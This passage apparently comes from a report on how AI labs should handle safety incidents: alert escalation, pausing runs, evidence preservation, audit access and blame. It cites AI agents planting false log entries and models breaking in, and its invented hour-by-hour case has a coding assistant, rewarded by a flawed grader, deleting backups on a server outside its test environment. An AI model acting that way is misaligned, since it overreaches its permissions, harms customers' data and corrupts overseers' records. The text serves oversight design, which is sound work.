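Each model has one executive, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The executive can obtain any record about the model and stop any run that uses it, without asking the team that owns the run. The executive also needs a working technical means of stopping runs. OpenAI is building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, so a responder would not have to search for each copy.

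Pausing a run should be easier than restarting it. The person who receives an alert should be able to pause the run without approval, but only the executive should be able to restart it, and only after someone has both explained the behaviour and repaired the damage. OpenAI's restart of 7 July 2026 would not have met these conditions.

Each alert goes to one named person. If that person does not accept it within 15 minutes, the system pages a second person, and if neither has accepted it after another 15 minutes, the system pauses the run. If each person answers 80% of night-time pages in time and their failures are independent, both will miss 4% of night-time alerts (20% of 20%), and the automatic pause covers those cases. The Houston doctors received their alerts simultaneously, so each could leave the work to the other. Here only one person has the alert at any moment, and the system displays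 that person's name.

Investigators have no standing access to users' conversations or to the weights. In an emergency, they request particular records and give a reason, and a privacy or security officer from outside the team under investigation approves the request. The access expires after a few hours, and software logs everything the investigators open.

A separate team keeps the logs. Other teams and the models can add entries but cannot change or delete them. The team keeping the logs does not need to read the conversations in them, so it can store them encrypted while someone else holds the key.

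"Moderate" evidence means that researchers compared outcomes with and without something similar. "Weak" evidence comes from individual cases, correlations or a company's own account. No part has strong evidence from AI labs.

| Part of the design | Case that supports it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Register of artifacts and owners | Equifax did not find its vulnerable portal, and OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint | Weak. Studies of Windows link scattered ownership to faults, but nobody tested a register |
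| One executive with power over records and runs | A regulator could say what TSB's technology chief should have checked | Weak. Clear responsibility helped afterwards but did not prevent the failure |
| One recipient, then escalation | Clinicians followed up far more possible cancers after a call than after an email | Moderate. A randomised comparison supports the whole procedure, but in clinics |
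| Logged emergency access | Anthropic's engineers could not see conversations they needed to reproduce faults | Weak. Nobody measured the delay |
| Logs kept by a separate team | OpenAI's agents planted false entries in some transcripts | Weak for the remedy, though the danger is real |
| Internal audit of the other parts | US inspectors looked at a queue that an official had called repaired, and found otherwise | Weak. TSB had auditors too |

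The evidence for the alert rule supports persistence more than naming one person, because emails in the cancer study mostly went unanswered even though they also had a single recipient.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a lab is testing a new version of the coding assistant that likes tidy folders.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday, 2:00 a.m. | A monitor detects that the assistant has deleted backups on a server outside its test environment. The system pages the evaluation engineer on duty. |
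| 2:15 | The engineer has not answered, so the system pages the safety lead, who accepts the alert. |
| 2:25 | She cannot show that the alert is false, so she pauses the run. |
| 2:35 | The log team starts copying the evidence and suspends the routine deletion of old records. |
| 3:00 | The model's executive joins. The register shows that 40 customers are already trying out a closely related checkpoint. He removes its permission to delete files but leaves it running. |
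| 4:00 | An investigator asks for the trial's records of deleted files. A privacy officer approves four hours of access to those records and nothing else. |
| 6:00 | The investigator finds that two customers have lost work. The executive's staff contact both and help them restore it. |
| 9:00 | The register leads the investigator to the owner of a grader, who explains that it gave extra credit for tidy folders. |
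| Monday | The test team asks to restart. The executive refuses until someone has tested a version trained without that rule and closed the route to the server. |

The safety lead pauses the test's programs instead of ending them, because ending a program erases its working memory. The log team copies that memory first and temporary files next. The checkpoint, grader, system prompt and permissions are less likely to be lost before morning, so the team can copy them a few minutes later. The team hashes each copy, records who made it and when, and stores it where neither the assistant nor the staff under investigation can alter it.

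Nobody repairs the server before then. OpenAI took similar care on 5 July 2026, when it preserved the storage of its compromised package service. This is probably one reason it could later date the first message-board post to 12 May.

The investigators also need a copy of the model that they can run in a closed environment but cannot take away. They could then rerun the assistant with altered evidence, as Anthropic did after its own models' break-ins.

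In the 6:00 note, the investigator separates observations from guesses. The investigator knows from the records that the assistant deleted backups and that two customers lost files, but is still guessing that training taught it to delete backups. The server's settings might be a better explanation. If the note mixed observations with guesses, the morning shift might spend hours arguing over the wrong theory.

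The design could still fail at 2:25. A safety lead who believed that deleting files was part of the test might dismiss the alert, which is one plausible explanation of what OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. She would have to write down her reason, but the executive wouldn't read it until morning, which might be too late. The monitor might also miss the deletions, so an employee who notices something odd should be able to start the same 15-minute clock.

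### Blame and learning

One objection to a register of owners is that it is also a list of people to blame. The safety lead in the example had ten minutes' warning of a problem that someone else had created months before. If she had made the wrong choice, she would have been named as the person responsible for it.

Health services have tried to reduce this danger by investigating how a whole system produced an incident, instead of looking for the person who caused it. For *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, Challinor, Berzins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 professionals at two English mental health trusts that had recently made the change. All of them considered the new investigations more thorough. But some said that blame had moved from frontline staff to middle managers, such as nursing matrons and clinical service leaders, though one of them thought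 this shift was fair.

Some interviewees also worried that an investigation of the system would miss an individual who had done wrong. Others described senior executives who still wanted to hold individuals accountable. One said executives would sometimes have resisted wide-ranging recommendations, as opposed to "individual supervision with the nurse".

The study is small and records impressions; Challinor and colleagues did not count who faced consequences before and after the change. Everyone they interviewed worked in safety, governance, operations or clinical leadership, and even the six who treated patients also had leadership duties. Ordinary nurses might have disagreed that blame had moved away from them, and managers may be especially quick to notice blame that falls on them. Still, the finding is a plausible warning for a lab, where evaluation leads and on-call leads would be in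 the managers' position.

A lab could separate two kinds of review. In the first, reviewers would investigate how the incident happened, and the lab would not use what staff said to discipline them. Different people would conduct the second, only if there were signs that someone had hidden information, deliberately broken a rule or repeatedly neglected a duty. In the tidy-folder case, the first reviewers would investigate why a grader could reward deletion and why the test could reach the server, and the second review would probably be unnecessary.

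The executive would answer to the board in either case, without being presumed guilty. The board would want to know whether the safety lead had enough staff, training and authority, which the executive decides, not the safety lead. This would also make it harder to leave the blame with middle managers.

Staff should also never face a penalty for pausing a run in good faith, even if the alert turns out to be false. Otherwise the named recipient has a personal reason to let the run continue. Some blame will probably remain under any of these rules. Several people in the mental health study thought colleagues still felt blamed after investigations that were meant to be blameless.

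### Theft, privacy and delay

Giving investigators access creates new opportunities for theft and snooping. Gomez and colleagues rate technical material, including weights and logs, as the most dangerous to share, but they think auditors can say little about a model without it. They suggest secure rooms, different levels of access for different people and short, monitored sessions. As a precedent, they cite Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. OpenAI gave it time-limited access to the private reasoning of two models and restricted how much it could request at once.

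A thief who stole the register would know where every checkpoint was. Most staff should therefore see only the entries they work with, and very few people should see where the weights are stored. These limits make the register less convenient, and a responder will sometimes have to wake somebody up to read an entry.

Staff may also be tempted to overuse emergency access. A curious engineer can describe almost any complaint as urgent, and a tired privacy officer may approve the request. The board could ask each quarter how many requests staff made, how many the officers refused and how many led to the discovery of a real fault. If officers have refused none of several hundred requests, the approval step is probably a formality.

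Researchers may object more to delay. False alarms will stop useful work, and audits take time from the people who understand the models best. Schuett accepts that an audit could delay a launch by weeks or months if it found serious flaws in the testing.

Short pauses should be much less disruptive. If a lab has 50 runs in progress, and ten false alarms a month each pause one run for two hours, it loses 20 of about 36,000 run-hours, or less than 0.1%. Pausing the largest training run would waste far more computing time, because thousands of chips would sit idle. But missing a real alarm can also lead to long pauses. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

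Hundreds of false alarms would waste computing time, but the bigger problem would be that people would start dismissing alerts by habit, as overloaded family doctors do. The monitor therefore also needs an owner, responsible for keeping false alarms rare enough that staff still read every alert.

### Work that no person wrote

AI agents make authorship a poor guide to responsibility. Suppose one agent writes the tidy-folder grader, a second reviews it, and a third adds it to the training run. The edit history would list three software identities and no person. In the design above, the grader still has an owner, because ownership comes from accepting a duty, regardless of who wrote the code. The lab can require the grader to have a human owner before the training system loads it.

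But owners may then have to answer for work they cannot inspect. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) describes a similar position in an imagined therapy service. Several chatbots talk to patients, and one human therapist takes over when the software flags a dangerous reply. The therapist is responsible for what goes wrong but has little chance to prevent it.

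A lab could put its engineers in the same position. If agents propose 500 changes a day and an owner can read 40 of them carefully, requiring the owner to approve all 500 will produce 460 signatures that mean very little. It would be more honest to let the agents make low-risk changes alone and require careful human review of anything that affects rewards, permissions or logs. Somebody has to decide which changes need review, and that decision is small enough for one executive to understand and defend.

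Percy and d'Avila Garcez suggest that sufficiently autonomous agents will need to be held accountable, much as other users are. An agent can help explain what happened, and a lab should keep the agent's account of its actions. But the lab can retrain or delete the agent without learning who let it access the server, and customers who lost their files would still need a person to ask about the incident.
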